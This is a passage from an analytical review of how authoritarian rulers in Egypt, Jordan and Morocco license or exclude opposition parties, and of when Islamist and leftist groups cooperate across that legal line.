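Activists had been discussing the movement since about 2003 and had announced it in September, before the rejections. The rejections could have added to its founders' anger without being the reason they began. Other scholars emphasize the Palestinian uprising of 2000 and the Iraq war, which had already led many of the same people to protest. Ueno's argument may explain why Morocco, which licensed most of its secular parties and one Islamist party, had no similar movement of rejected parties. It also implies that a ruler who admits too few opponents can cause the cooperation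 he wanted to prevent.

### How opposition could support the regime

The political scientist Holger Albrecht asked why Egypt had a lasting opposition that never changed the political system. In *Political Opposition and Authoritarian Rule in Egypt* (2008), a dissertation focused on 2002 to 2007, he argued that opposition was an integral part of this kind of authoritarian regime. In his view, parliament, elections, courts and civic associations helped the state control its critics but also gave them real opportunities to take part in politics. He distinguished this opposition from resistance movements, which reject the system altogether.

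Connected in Cairo's *The Ironies of Opposition* (2014) summarizes some benefits to Mubarak that Albrecht identified in a later book. Protests and websites gave discontented people an alternative to revolutionary activity, and taking part in them moderated their positions. A tolerated opposition also helped the government look more democratic to foreign allies, which was useful when the United States was pressing it to reform.

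Albrecht's account depends much less on fear than Lust-Okar's does. In Lust-Okar's account, the ruler gains when a licensed party decides not to march, but in Albrecht's the ruler can gain even when it marches, as long as the protest stays within limits. This helps explain why Mubarak tolerated so much criticism in the 2000s. But it also makes the argument hard to test, since both silence and protest could count as support for the regime. Connected in Cairo also objects that Albrecht is unclear about what went wrong in January 2011, when a routine protest became an uprising.

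### The party system since 2013

The Washington Institute explained that after Mubarak fell, a new law let parties form by notifying a committee of judges. The Brotherhood founded a legal party, and the Wafd and Karama joined its electoral alliance in 2011, then left in disputes over places on the candidate lists. The Brotherhood's candidate, Mohamed Morsi, won the presidency in 2012. Moussa recounts that a front of mostly secular parties formed against him that November, after he exempted his decisions from judicial review, and that the front called on the army to intervene in July 2013. Equal legal standing had allowed the Brotherhood and secular parties to form an alliance, but it had not given them a reason to trust each other with power.

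The army removed Morsi on July 3, 2013. The new government banned the Brotherhood and in December declared it a terrorist organization, ending the toleration that Sadat and Mubarak had given it for much of their rule. The Nour party, which had backed Morsi's removal, stayed legal, although the constitution still prohibits religious parties. Nour belongs to the Salafi movement, which follows a stricter and more literal form of Islam than the Brotherhood does. Egypt, like Morocco, evidently licenses Islamists according to whether they accept the ruler.

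Secular parties kept their licenses but gained little from them. Carnegie Endowment (2015) blamed this on a harsh law against street protests and an electoral law that disadvantaged parties. Carnegie Endowment (2017) found that the state had systematically marginalized even the parties that agreed to take part. Egypt officially had 87 parties in September 2025. President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, who led the army in 2013, belongs to none of them, and Moussa points out that no party is therefore formally in power or in opposition.

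Many of these parties compete to support Sisi. When the Wafd's leader prepared to run against Sisi in 2018, most of his colleagues refused to back him. Sisi won almost 90 percent of the vote in the December 2023 presidential election. One of his three opponents, Farid Zahran of the Social Democratic Party, received 4 percent. Tagammu had suspended Zahran in the 1980s, and he had helped organize protests in the early 2000s. A former leader of Karama withdrew before collecting enough signatures to run, amid reports that the authorities were harassing his supporters.

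Fear that the Brotherhood would join a march can explain little of this restraint, because the state has left the Brotherhood with hardly any capacity to march. Sisi relies more on making all protest dangerous and on offering parties seats they could not easily win alone. In the parliamentary elections of late 2025, a single pro-government list ran unopposed for the seats reserved for party lists. Several licensed opposition parties, including the Social Democrats, had accepted places on it.

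## What does Jordan show about legalizing most of the opposition?

Jordan is the contrast case in Lust-Okar's study. King Hussein legalized leftist, nationalist and Islamist parties together in 1992, and for more than twenty years no major opposition group was banned while its rivals were legal. Her argument implies that opponents in this position will join forces and keep up the pressure. Jordan's opposition groups did so over the election law and relations with Israel, but the evidence that they did so over austerity is much weaker. Since 2015 the state has moved towards a divided structure by excluding the Muslim Brotherhood while keeping its party legal.

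### From no parties to twenty

King Hussein banned political parties in 1957, after a failed coup and a quarrel with a socialist-led parliament. According to Gandhi's *Institutions and Policies under Dictatorship* (2008), candidates had to run as independents in the 1962 and 1967 elections, and by 1978 the king had sidelined parliament in favor of a council of sixty advisers.

Lust-Okar classifies the structure in these decades as unified, but the king did not treat all his opponents alike. The Stimson Center's *Is This the End of the Muslim Brotherhood in Jordan* explains that the state long tolerated the Brotherhood's charities, mosques and professional associations, and sometimes cooperated with them, because officials thought they absorbed dissent and were easy to monitor. The Brotherhood therefore had more to lose than the leftists did, so the structure was not fully unified.

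An economic crisis ended the ban. In April 1989 the government raised fuel prices under an agreement with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and riots broke out in the southern town of Ma'an, whose people had traditionally supported the king. According to MERIP's *Bread Riots in Jordan* (1996), Hussein first threatened to crack down, then asked his prime minister to resign and began a national dialogue. The dialogue produced the National Charter, under which the king would legalize parties and the opposition would work within the monarchy. Hassan II had set much the same condition in Morocco, but Hussein offered legalization on these terms to all the main opposition movements at once.

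Jordanians voted in November 1989, while parties were still banned. Gandhi cites forecasts that Islamists would win between seven and fifteen of the 80 seats. They won 34, and nationalists and leftists won another ten, so opponents of the government held a majority. When the new prime minister first appeared before parliament, deputies spent three days attacking the government's economic record.

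The Political Parties Law of September 1992 let parties apply for licenses. Amawi, in *The 1993 elections in Jordan*, counts 20 licensed parties by the November 1993 election, including the Islamic Action Front (IAF), the Brotherhood's political arm. Robinson (2009), in *Defensive Democratization in Jordan*, writes that the reforms minimized the security services' role in repressing opponents, which should have made joint protest less risky.

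### Did the opponents work together?

The 1994 peace treaty with Israel gave Islamist and secular parties a common cause, and they campaigned together against normal relations. The political scientist Janine Clark has studied their alliances closely. King Hussein had decided on the treaty himself, largely to repair relations with Washington, so the campaign opposed the king's own policy, unlike Morocco's marches in support of the Palestinians.

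MERIP's *More than a Mob* (2003) describes later marches, under Hussein's son Abdullah II, in which crowds demanded an end to the treaty and tried to reach the Israeli embassy. Organizers needed permits and were personally liable for any damage. The Islamists struggled to remain both leaders of the opposition and allies of the regime. The treaty thus brought opponents together, but Jordan kept it. The opponents did not keep escalating until they won, as Lust-Okar expects of moderates in a unified structure.

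Austerity is a harder test. On August 13, 1996 the government ended its wheat subsidies, and bread prices doubled. Three days later more than 1,000 people demonstrated in Karak, a southern town of 25,000, and their protest turned into a riot that spread to other towns. The army occupied Karak until August 25. Police arrested about 200 people and targeted members of leftist parties. Officials said they had evidence that members of the Jordanian Baath party, which was close to Iraq, had incited the crowd. Khalil Haddadin, a Baathist member of parliament, replied that some members had taken part but that no party had played a role.

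If Haddadin was right, no leaders organized the riots, so the riots are little help in testing a theory of opposition leaders. If he was hiding his party's role, the parties still feared punishment for unruly protest even though they were legal. Neither reading supports the claim that legalization led opponents to mobilize jointly against austerity. The crowds were also careful not to attack the King, chanting "Long live the King" while calling for the prime minister to go.

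Later economic protests drew a wider mix of people. Good Authority's *Youth revolts and political opposition in Jordan* reports that Islamists, unionists and former members of parliament freely joined them, but that most of the young protesters belonged to no organization. This shows that Islamists were willing to protest alongside other groups, but not that party leaders could start a protest.

The best evidence for joint pressure is the boycott of the 1997 parliamentary election. The IAF, other opposition parties and several popular politicians, including former prime ministers, refused to take part because of the 1993 election law. Satloff (1997), in *Jordan*, reports that Marwan Muasher, a Jordanian diplomat, said that neither the regime nor the IAF wanted this outcome and that even opponents of the Islamists thought their presence improved government. An opposition that the ruler wants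 in parliament can therefore put pressure on him by boycotting elections.

Fifteen years later, after the protests of 2011, they were still making the same demand. The Washington Institute reported in 2012 that the IAF, leftists, pan-Arabists and new youth movements all rejected the law. The government had kept the law but added 27 seats for national lists, in a parliament of 150. This persistence after a partial concession is close to what Lust-Okar predicts. But a boycott is much safer than a banned march, so it is weaker evidence of how much risk the parties would take for one another.

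Jordan's opposition groups had equal legal standing but still split over the Syrian civil war, a dispute unrelated to who held a license. According to MERIP's *Resurgent Protests Confront New and Old Red Lines in Jordan* (2019), many secular leftists and nationalists among the country's activists supported President Bashar al-Assad, while most Islamists opposed him.

The IAF also restrained itself, which looks more like how a licensed party behaves in a divided structure. By 1997, according to Satloff, it had never run more than 39 candidates for the 80 seats. It kept the number two short of a majority so as not to look like a threat to the regime. A party can evidently fear losing its place even when the ruler has admitted its rivals too.

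### How one vote each cost the Islamists seats

Hussein limited the opposition mainly by changing how Jordanians voted. In August 1993, shortly after dismissing parliament, his government used emergency powers to change the election law by decree. Previously, voters could cast as many votes as their district had seats. The new law gave each voter only one vote, although most districts still elected several members.

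The ACE Project, a reference work on elections, explains why this hurt the Brotherhood. Many voters in 1989 were believed to have given their first vote or two to relatives and the rest to Islamists. With only one vote, they would have to choose, and the king believed most would choose family.

A hypothetical district with four seats and 10,000 voters illustrates the effect. Five clans each have a candidate, and 9,000 voters put their own clan's candidate first. When voters have several votes, 5,000 of these give their spare votes to the Brotherhood's three candidates, and the other 4,000 leave theirs unused. The remaining 1,000 voters put the Brotherhood first, and when they have only one vote, they all give it to the same Islamist.

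| Candidate | Four votes each | One vote each |
|---|---|---|
| Islamist 1 | 6,000, elected | 1,000 |
| Islamist 2 | 6,000, elected | 0 |
| Islamist 3 | 6,000, elected | 0 |
| Clan A | 2,400, elected | 2,400, elected |
| Clan B | 2,100 | 2,100, elected |
| Clan C | 1,800 | 1,800, elected |
| Clan D | 1,500 | 1,500, elected |
| Clan E | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The Islamists fall from three seats to none, although voters' opinions of them haven't changed. The one-vote rule also makes it harder for a party to turn support into seats. In a four-seat district, a candidate needs more than a fifth of the vote, here at least 2,001 votes, to be certain of winning. A party with 4,200 loyal voters could win two seats by splitting them evenly between two candidates, but if 3,500 of them chose the more popular candidate, the other would get only 700 votes and probably lose.

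The actual change was smaller than in the example. The IAF won 16 of 80 seats (20 percent) in 1993, and independent Islamists won a few more. The 1989 total of 34 also included independents. The University of Jordan estimated that the Brotherhood's own candidates won about 30 percent of the seats that year, or roughly 24, so the movement itself lost about eight.

The new rule removed a bonus in seats that the Brotherhood had gained from being well organized, so it wasn't simply a way of cheating the Islamists. By the same estimates, the Brotherhood had won 30 percent of the seats in 1989 with less than 20 percent of the vote, while candidates who supported the monarchy had won only 40 percent of the seats with nearly 60 percent of the vote. In 1993 the IAF won 20 percent of the seats with about 17 percent of the vote.

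The distribution of seats between districts is harder to defend. The government did not change it in 1993, and Amawi shows how much it favored areas loyal to the king. Amman's second district, where many politically active Palestinians lived, had 391,849 people and three seats. Ma'an had 79,090 people and five seats. Each seat in Amman's second district represented more than eight times as many people as one in Ma'an. Reserved seats for Christians, Circassians, Chechens and Bedouin also gave groups that the regime considered loyal more seats than their numbers justified.

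The one-vote rule also made electoral alliances less useful. In 1989, in districts with a reserved Christian seat, the Brotherhood told its supporters to give one of their votes to a Christian ally. After 1993, a supporter who voted for an ally had no vote left for the Brotherhood. This method differs from the one Lust-Okar describes in Morocco, because Jordan's king reduced what opponents could gain by cooperating in elections without punishing them for it. The law made opponents compete for votes, but it also gave them a shared grievance that brought them together in the boycott.

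### Excluding the Brotherhood but not its party

The state began to separate the Brotherhood from its party in 2015. That February, Abdul Majid al-Thneibat, a former leader of the Jordanian Brotherhood, applied to register a splinter group called the Muslim Brotherhood Society. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the similar name enabled the state to withdraw the original group's license. Thneibat's group then took over the original group's most important offices and some of its money. Some Brotherhood hard-liners accused him of working with the state for personal advantage. The IAF kept its license, and in 2016 it ended a long boycott and ran for parliament in a wider coalition. Brookings' *Is Jordan's Islamist phoenix rising again* estimates that the coalition won 16 of 130 seats.

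In July 2020 Jordan's courts ruled that the original Brotherhood was dissolved because it had not put its legal status in order. At first the state did little to enforce either this ruling or a 2022 parties law that barred party names with a religious meaning. In The New Arab's *Jordan's Islamic Action Front rejects order to change party name* (2026), the IAF's leader, Wael al-Saqqa, said that the party had registered again under the new law in 2023 and that nobody had objected to its name.

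The September 2024 election took place during mass protests against Israel's war in Gaza. The IAF won 31 of 138 seats, 17 of them from party lists, and became the largest bloc in parliament, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

In April 2025 the security services said they had broken up a sabotage plot by people linked to the Brotherhood who had made rockets and drones. On April 23 the interior ministry outlawed the movement's activities. Membership and promotion of its ideology became illegal, according to Chatham House's *Jordan’s ban on the Muslim Brotherhood is no surprise* (2025). *Is this the final chapter*, a commentary in The Jordan Times, argued that the government was enforcing the old court ruling, not closing down the Islamist movement as a whole.

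The IAF distanced itself from the Brotherhood that evening, describing itself as "entirely separate from any other entity", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Jordan Bans Muslim Brotherhood, Declares Group Illegal*. It also suspended several members suspected of involvement in the plot. Police searched its offices too, so it had good reason to fear that it would be banned next.

### The party since the ban

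The IAF first resisted the state's terms for keeping its license, then accepted them. In January 2026 the United States designated the Jordanian Brotherhood a terrorist group. The next month Jordan's election commission ordered the IAF to change its name and bylaws. Saqqa refused, arguing that the rule on names applied only to new parties. The commission had raised complaints with six parties, four of which agreed to make changes, so the IAF was not its only target.

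In late April the party gave way and renamed itself Hizb al-Umma, or the Umma Party. *Umma* can mean the nation or the worldwide community of Muslims. Kuttab reports in *Islamic Action Front changed its name to Hizb Al Umma* that some leaders had wanted to confront the government but the moderates prevailed. The new bylaws commit the party to the constitution and the parties law.

The state rewarded this compliance. The newspaper Al-Quds al-Arabi (2026) reported in June that the authorities had released detained Islamist leaders and activists on bail after the change of name, but kept their cases open. The authorities also told Islamists that the Brotherhood no longer legally existed and that they should move to the licensed party. Hundreds of the Brotherhood's members had not. Some were reluctant to give their registration papers to a party whose internal elections the commission could supervise.

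The party was still legal and active in late 2026, although lawyers who had founded an earlier Umma Party were challenging its right to the name in court, according to Saraya News (2026). In October it elected Ahmad Qatawneh, a member of parliament who had sat on the Brotherhood's executive committee, to chair the Shura Council, its top decision-making body.

A week later a court sentenced seven Brotherhood leaders and activists over money they said they had raised for Gaza. Khaberni's *أحكام بالسجن بحق 7 من قادة الإخوان في الأردن* (2026) reports that two received six months in prison and five received three years, all subject to appeal. One of the five was Ahmad Zarqan. FDD's *Jordan's Muslim Brotherhood Wing Opts for a Cosmetic Rebrand* (2026) had named him that spring as head of the same Shura Council. FDD, a Washington research institute that wants tougher action against the Brotherhood,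 considers the renaming largely cosmetic.

The Umma Party has also gained influence in parliament. In early November, four other blocs agreed to divide parliament's leadership posts among themselves, leaving the party out. Its candidate, Malik al-Tahrawi, still won one of the two assistant speaker posts with 84 votes, according to the Jordanian daily Al-Ghad (2026). The party holds 31 seats, so at least 53 of those votes must have come from other members. Days later, al-Tahrawi joined a call to review the laws on terrorism and extremism, according to Jordan News' *Parliamentary Memo Calls for Tougher Anti-Terrorism Measures* (2026).

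### A license that separates a party from its parent

The Umma Party's public conduct fits part of Lust-Okar's theory, since the party has distanced itself from an excluded group and given up its name to keep its license. But she wrote about licensed parties facing an excluded rival, whereas this party has had to separate from the movement that created it and with which it has shared leaders. Declaring independence is easy and doesn't show that the old ties have ended.

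Lust-Okar also expects rulers with divided structures to let the excluded group grow, but Jordan is dismantling the Brotherhood and trying to bring its members into the licensed party. If most of them joined it, the structure would become more unified again.

It is not yet clear whether Jordan's leftists and nationalists will avoid the Brotherhood now that it is illegal. Tahrawi's election shows that many deputies will support the Umma Party, but they risked little by voting for its candidate because the party is legal and the ballot was secret.

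The party also hasn't had a clear occasion to accept or refuse a joint protest. The Atlantic Council reports that after the ban the Islamist movement chose not to challenge the security forces aggressively. Stockwood (2026) reports in *Continued Crackdown on Civic Freedoms* that the authorities have repeatedly banned demonstrations in solidarity with the Palestinians and imprisoned critics. Because the authorities restrict protest in general, the party's absence from the streets can't show that it stays away from the Brotherhood for fear of losing its license.

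## Why do Islamists and leftists sometimes cooperate across the legal line?

Licensed and excluded groups cooperate mostly when the ruler tolerates the cause they share, or when the licensed partner has little to lose. Most research on this cooperation concerns Islamists and leftists, who disagree about religion and often differ in legal status too, so it is hard to tell which difference keeps them from cooperating.

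### Three things called cooperation

In *The Dynamics of Opposition Cooperation in the Arab World*, Kraetzschmar collected studies of opposition alliances in seven Arab countries. He defines cooperation as any public joint action short of a merger, which includes both a single march and a ten-year alliance, although the two carry very different risks.

In a single-issue campaign, groups protest or petition together without having to agree on anything else. Moroccan parties have done this with Justice and Charity in support of the Palestinians.

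In an electoral pact, groups share a list of candidates or divide up districts. Before Yemen's 2003 election, the Islamist party Islah promised not to run in 30 districts where the Socialists had a better chance, and the Socialists promised not to campaign in 130 districts where Islah had a better chance.

In a lasting alliance, groups work together for years towards changes they have agreed on, as Chile's opposition did to remove Augusto Pinochet.

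Lust-Okar's argument rules out only one kind of cooperation, in which a licensed party joins an excluded group to protest against the ruler without his approval. It gives neither licensed parties nor excluded groups a reason to avoid working among themselves. Electoral pacts across the legal line are possible if the ruler allows them, as Mubarak did in 1984 and 1987. A lasting alliance between a licensed party and an excluded group should be the rarest form of cooperation, because the party would have to risk its license for years and a shared program would almost certainly include demands on the ruler.

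### Does ideology keep them apart?

Opponents with little in common had united to remove authoritarian rulers in Eastern Europe and Latin America. In *Divided they stand, divided they fail*, the political scientist Francesco Cavatorta asked why Moroccans with the same incentive formed only brief alliances on single issues. Drawing on interviews and on the writings of Abdessalam Yassine, the founder of Justice and Charity, he concluded that Morocco's Islamists and secular groups "fear each other more than they fear the continuation of authoritarian rule".

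The two sides wanted similar reforms but disagreed about the role of religion. Yassine called for free elections and an elected assembly to discuss a new constitution, and both sides cited the same United Nations figures on Moroccan poverty. But Yassine wanted democracy to lead to a state based on Islam, while the secular groups wanted religion kept out of public policy. A former leftist prisoner told Cavatorta that most Islamists would use democratic procedures to take power and then impose a theocracy.

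Cavatorta added two other reasons. First, secular parties could guess the result of a free election. Opponents in other regions' transitions could not know how popular they were, but Arab elections had already shown that Islamists would do well and secular parties badly. A secular party that helped bring about democracy would therefore be helping a rival it feared. The second reason was European money. In 2006 the European Union gave Moroccan civil society groups 11 million dirhams, about $1.5 million, none of it to an Islamist organization.

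He did not think repression and co-optation alone could explain the division. Many rulers lack the resources to repress or buy off all their opponents all the time, and co-optation works only on parties that want what the ruler offers. This is a fair objection to accounts based on patronage, but a weaker one to Lust-Okar's, because withdrawing a license requires very few resources.

Cavatorta considered Morocco's parties too discredited to represent real opposition, so he mainly compared Justice and Charity, an illegal Islamist group, with legal secular associations. Their mutual distrust could therefore come from the difference in ideology or the difference in legal status.

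### Votes and cabinet posts

*Left–Islamist Opposition Cooperation in Morocco* (Wegner and Pellicer, 2011) avoids this problem by studying two licensed parties, the Islamist PJD and the socialist USFP. After a disappointing election in 2007, the PJD decided that it could not reform Morocco through parliament alone and sought an alliance with the USFP to press for democratic reform. The USFP's leaders refused, saying that their party stood for modernity, secularism and gender equality and the PJD for the opposite.

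Wegner and Pellicer tested this explanation by comparing PJD and USFP supporters in the World Values Survey, which questioned 2,264 Moroccans in 2001–2002 and 1,200 in 2007. In the earlier survey, about 63 percent of each party's supporters agreed that men make better political leaders, compared with more than 80 percent of supporters of Istiqlal, the USFP's long-standing ally. On most questions, the PJD's supporters were only slightly more conservative than the USFP's, and Wegner and Pellicer concluded that the USFP's leaders were using ideology as a pretext.

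But the earlier survey included only 19 PJD supporters and the later one only 40 USFP supporters, and a percentage based on 40 people can easily be off by 15 points. Some gaps were also fairly wide. In 2007 almost half of the PJD's supporters thought politicians who don't believe in God are unfit for office, compared with 32 percent of the USFP's. Party leaders may also care more about such questions than their voters do. The comparison with Istiqlal is more persuasive, because it shows that the USFP was willing to govern with a party whose supporters were generally more conservative than the PJD's.

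Local politicians provide better evidence. After the 2009 municipal elections, USFP councillors in several towns formed coalitions with the PJD against their leaders' wishes. The PJD helped elect a socialist mayor in Agadir, and the USFP helped elect an Islamist mayor in Tétouan. These coalitions suggest that ideology did not make cooperation between the parties impossible.

Wegner and Pellicer interviewed leaders, activists and councillors and concluded that cabinet posts mattered most. The USFP's national leaders were in government and would have had to leave it to join a campaign for reform, whereas the councillors had no cabinet posts to lose. Driss Lachgar, a USFP leader who had argued for closer ties with the PJD, dropped the idea after he became a minister. Unequal electoral strength also mattered. The USFP's vote had fallen from 884,061 in 1997 to 408,945 in 2007, so it stood to gain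 less than the PJD from free elections.

The state tried to stop the local coalitions even though both parties were legal. One USFP councillor told Wegner and Pellicer that the governor had phoned and threatened him. When his council met to vote the coalition into office, thugs stormed the city hall and broke the ballot box. The two parties then brought in Istiqlal, whose votes they didn't need, because "one cannot put pressure on everybody". Lust-Okar's model leaves out such pressure on alliances between licensed parties.

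Matt Buehler noticed the same contrast between towns and national politics while working for a Moroccan newspaper in 2009. His book *Why Alliances Fail* (2018) compares nine alliances between leftists and Islamists in Morocco, Tunisia and Mauritania, some in national politics and others in cities or labor unions. He wanted to add a social explanation to Lust-Okar's institutional one.

Leftists and Islamists usually form alliances to defend themselves against a common threat, according to *The social base of divide-and-rule*, a paper based on more than 100 interviews in Arabic. In Buehler's theory, an alliance lasts if both parties depend on educated, urban supporters. A party that takes in rural voters, many of them illiterate and dependent on local patrons, becomes easier for the ruler to co-opt and then abandons its ally. The theory does not assume that either side is more likely to leave.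 In Morocco the unreliable partner was the leftist USFP, which Wegner and Pellicer found did better by 2007 in districts with more illiteracy. In Mauritania it was the Islamists, who joined leftists in opposing the August 2008 military coup but left the coalition within a year.

The PJD and the USFP had the same legal status in Rabat's parliament as in Agadir's city hall, so their licenses cannot explain why they cooperated in one and not the other. This shows that a ruler can divide two licensed parties without banning either, though it doesn't show that licenses are unimportant.

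### What Jordan's parties agreed to leave out

Licensed parties in Jordan cooperated for longer. In 1994 the opposition set up the Higher Committee for the Coordination of National Opposition Parties, which the political scientist Janine Clark studied. *Islamists at the Ballot Box* (Barsalou 2005) summarizes her findings. The committee then had 13 member parties, including the Islamic Action Front, the Communists and two Baathist parties. They took turns as spokesperson for three months each, while a permanent group drawn from the six largest parties set the agenda. The member parties jointly wrote to the king and issued press statements.

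Clark found no evidence that the Islamic Action Front had compromised on its core positions to cooperate. The parties worked together on issues like foreign policy and the regime's restrictions on politics, but the Islamists would not bargain over women's rights or the application of Islamic law. They opposed, for instance, a temporary law that gave women the right to an uncontested divorce.

Ideology thus did less to prevent these parties from working together than to limit what they did together. They kept the committee going for more than a decade by avoiding the subjects that divided them, but despite their shared legal status, they never agreed on what kind of state should replace the one they criticized.

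### Why an excluded group wants a licensed partner

Two scholars of Egypt seem to disagree about how repression affects cooperation. Wegner and Pellicer report Maha Abdelrahman's finding that harsh repression made the Muslim Brotherhood more eager for allies, because it felt "the need to work in the shadow of other groups". Dina Shehata compared more than a dozen successful and failed attempts at alliance. She found that repression had prevented the Brotherhood from cooperating with other opposition groups, and that alliances flourished when the government relaxed its controls.

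Both can be right if repression makes the Brotherhood more eager for a legal partner's protection and the legal partner more afraid to provide it. Lust-Okar's model makes the same assumption.

Abdelrahman's later article on the Egyptian left, "With the Islamists?—Sometimes. With the State?—Never!", takes its title from a slogan of the Revolutionary Socialists, a small group that, like the Brotherhood, had no license. Leftists like these had less reason than a licensed party to fear being seen with the Brotherhood.

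### Two outsiders in Morocco

Justice and Charity's closest partner on the left is Democratic Way (Annahj Addimocrati), a Marxist-Leninist party that grew out of Ila al-Amam, whose members Hassan II jailed in the 1970s. The state recognizes Democratic Way, but the party excludes itself by refusing the king's terms. It boycotts elections and rejects Morocco's claim to Western Sahara.

*Cross-ideological coalitions under authoritarian regimes* (Casani 2020) uses interviews with activists in Rabat and Casablanca to explain why Islamists and leftists in Morocco drew closer after 2011 while those in other Arab countries moved apart. Casani concluded that Justice and Charity and its partners on the left, above all Democratic Way, could cooperate because they were excluded and had no electoral interests. The secular parties Cavatorta described feared that democracy would help the Islamists beat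 them, but a party that doesn't run for office has less reason to worry about losing seats.

The two sides had a violent history to overcome. *Islamistas e izquierda en la oposición política marroquí* (Casani Herranz, 2017) recounts that members of Islamic Youth murdered the trade unionist Omar Benjelloun in 1975, and that students from Justice and Charity fought Marxists at several universities around 1990. Leaders from both sides then got to know one another in prison in the early 1990s. Justice and Charity held four formal meetings with Democratic Way and other parties in 2007 and 2008. It proposed a minimal agreement among opponents of the regime. It was willing to work with secular people who tolerated religion, but not with those hostile to religion or with Islamists who rejected democracy.

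When protests began in 2011, Justice and Charity joined on several conditions, including that nobody use violence and no side impose its opinions. The partners agreed on slogans and tactics but put off discussing what they would build afterwards. Casani Herranz calls this cooperation "technical". The delay caused trouble within months, when Justice and Charity quarreled with the Unified Socialist Party, a licensed left-wing party, over women's rights and freedom of conscience.

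*Leftist-Islamist cross-ideological opposition and cooperation in Morocco* (Eyre, 2024) describes what became of these partnerships. The Democratic Federation of the Left, which includes the Unified Socialist Party and takes part in elections, broke with Justice and Charity in March 2014. It called the movement anti-democratic and accused it of betraying the protests by leaving them early. The federation also fell out with Democratic Way over elections and Western Sahara. By then, Justice and Charity and Democratic Way were isolated from the other leftist groups, and they moved closer together.

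Their leaders now meet at symposiums to compare views on Moroccan politics, and their members work together in unions and attend the same protests. Before the 2021 election they jointly called for a boycott. Both cite the USFP as proof that taking part in elections ruins a party. Eyre does not describe a common program, though, so even these two allies seem to agree mainly on what they oppose.

### Marching for Palestine after 2020

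Licensed and excluded groups in Morocco cooperate mainly through campaigns for the Palestinians. In 2007 a leading activist told a researcher that it was possible to bring out millions of people for Palestine but not over the price of bread or the constitution. *Foreign Policy and Domestic Opposition Spaces under Authoritarianism* (Casani, Colin and Fernández-Molina, 2025) compares how Moroccans responded to the Gaza wars that began in 2008 and 2023, using this interview and 13 others, official statements and press reports.

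During the first war, the cause carried little risk because the king also condemned Israel's offensive. Government ministers and the leaders of major parties marched at the head of demonstrations that a committee including Justice and Charity had helped call. The partners still argued, and members of a secular human rights association complained that some slogans made the cause too Islamic.

In December 2020 Morocco restored relations with Israel, so campaigning for the Palestinians now meant opposing the king's policy. That month, Islamist and secular groups formed the Moroccan Front for Supporting Palestine and Against Normalization, which included licensed and excluded members. After war broke out in October 2023, the front held protests across the country every Friday and large monthly marches in Rabat or Casablanca. Justice and Charity supplied much of the crowd. The PJD was not welcome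 in the front because its leader had signed the declaration with Israel. But the PJD and the USFP belonged to the older committee, which joined the front in calling the large marches.

The licensed parties' behavior only partly matches Lust-Okar's prediction. Those with seats in parliament largely stopped using it to criticize Morocco's relations with Israel, and Casani and colleagues conclude that the divide between included and excluded opponents deepened. Yet some licensed parties kept marching with Justice and Charity against a royal decision. The marchers seldom criticized the king, which may have kept the penalty low. The state may also have hesitated to punish parties for supporting a popular cause, since by 2024 only 13 percent of Moroccans favored relations with Israel.

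### The cases by legal status

The table sorts the main cases by the partners' legal status. It includes Buehler's Tunisian case, an alliance between Islamists and leftists that formed in 2005.

| Partners' status | Partners | Ideologies | What they did together | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed with licensed | PJD and USFP, national politics | Opposed | Nothing lasting | USFP leaders refused an alliance |
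| Licensed with licensed | PJD and USFP, some Moroccan towns | Opposed | Governed | Formed in 2009 despite state pressure, and lasted beyond 2011 |
| Licensed with licensed | Jordan's Islamists and leftists | Opposed | Met regularly, on a limited agenda | Began in 1994, still active in 2005 |
| Excluded with excluded | Justice and Charity and Democratic Way | Opposed | Boycotts, protests, union work | Grew from 2011, still active in 2024 |
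| Licensed with excluded | PJD and Justice and Charity | Both Islamist | Single-issue marches | No formal alliance |
| Licensed with excluded | Morocco's electoral left and Justice and Charity | Opposed | Protests of 2011 | The left broke with it in 2014 |
| Licensed with excluded | Members of the Moroccan Front | Mixed | Single-issue campaign | Began in 2020, still active in 2024 |
| Licensed with excluded | Egyptian parties and the Brotherhood | Mixed | Electoral pacts | Mubarak allowed them |
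| Licensed with excluded | Tunisia's Islamists and leftists | Opposed | Lasting alliance | Held until 2014 |

### Is cooperation across the line rarer, shorter or riskier?

Nobody has counted every alliance and every failed attempt, so the studies cannot show that cooperation across the legal line is rarer than cooperation between groups on the same side of it. Single-issue campaigns across the line are common in Morocco. Lasting alliances across it are harder to find, and the table includes only one, in Tunisia.

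Tunisia is an important exception. Ennahda, a banned Islamist party, formed an alliance there with leftist parties that included Ettakatol, which had a license. Buehler credits the alliance with helping Tunisia become a democracy after 2011. Ettakatol held no seats in parliament under the dictator Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, so it had much less to lose than the USFP, which had ministers. That fits Lust-Okar's premise that licensed parties hold back to protect what they have gained. It also means that a license alone may not restrain a party if the ruler offers little with it.

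Alliances across the legal line can outlast those between legal groups. In Morocco, the electoral left's partnership with Justice and Charity lasted about three years, and Democratic Way's has lasted more than a decade. Mauritania's leftists and Islamists, who were both legal, stayed together for less than a year. The Moroccan Front has outlasted the two shorter alliances, probably because its members have to agree on only one thing.

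The evidence on risk is also weaker than it looks. Wegner and Pellicer write that the PJD does not seek a formal alliance with Justice and Charity because this would probably expose it to more repression. This is very close to Lust-Okar's claim, but they cite her book for the general point and quote no PJD leader who gave this reason, so it does little to confirm her theory independently. The threats and violence they document in detail were against a coalition of two licensed parties. Bahrain's case against Wa'ad, which the government accused of supporting the dissolved al-Wefaq, is more direct evidence that a ruler will punish a licensed party for crossing the line.

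### Can the studies tell legal status from ideology?

Morocco allows a rough comparison of ideology and legal position, because groups there can share one without the other. The PJD keeps its distance from Justice and Charity although both are Islamist, while the Marxist-Leninist Democratic Way boycotts elections alongside Justice and Charity. We would expect the opposite if ideology mattered most. Justice and Charity has also got on better with Democratic Way than with the more moderate left-wing parties that run for parliament. *Islamist and Secular Forces in Morocco* (Masbah 2014) likewise found that interests usually outweigh ideology there, apart from occasional disputes over identity.

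This is evidence against ideology as the main cause, but it doesn't show that legal status is the main cause. The PJD and Justice and Charity disagree about the king's religious authority and compete for the same pious supporters, and either of these could keep them apart even if both groups were legal. The federation that broke with Justice and Charity in 2014 differed from it in both ideology and attitude to elections, so that break fits both explanations.

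Legal status may also result from a group's hostility to the regime. Justice and Charity and Democratic Way stay out of elections because they reject the king's terms, and that same hostility may have brought them together. *Social Movements, Parties, and Political Cleavages in Morocco*, a handbook chapter, supports this view, arguing that the main division among Moroccan opponents is between those who confront the regime and those who cooperate with it, and that religion matters less than it seems to.

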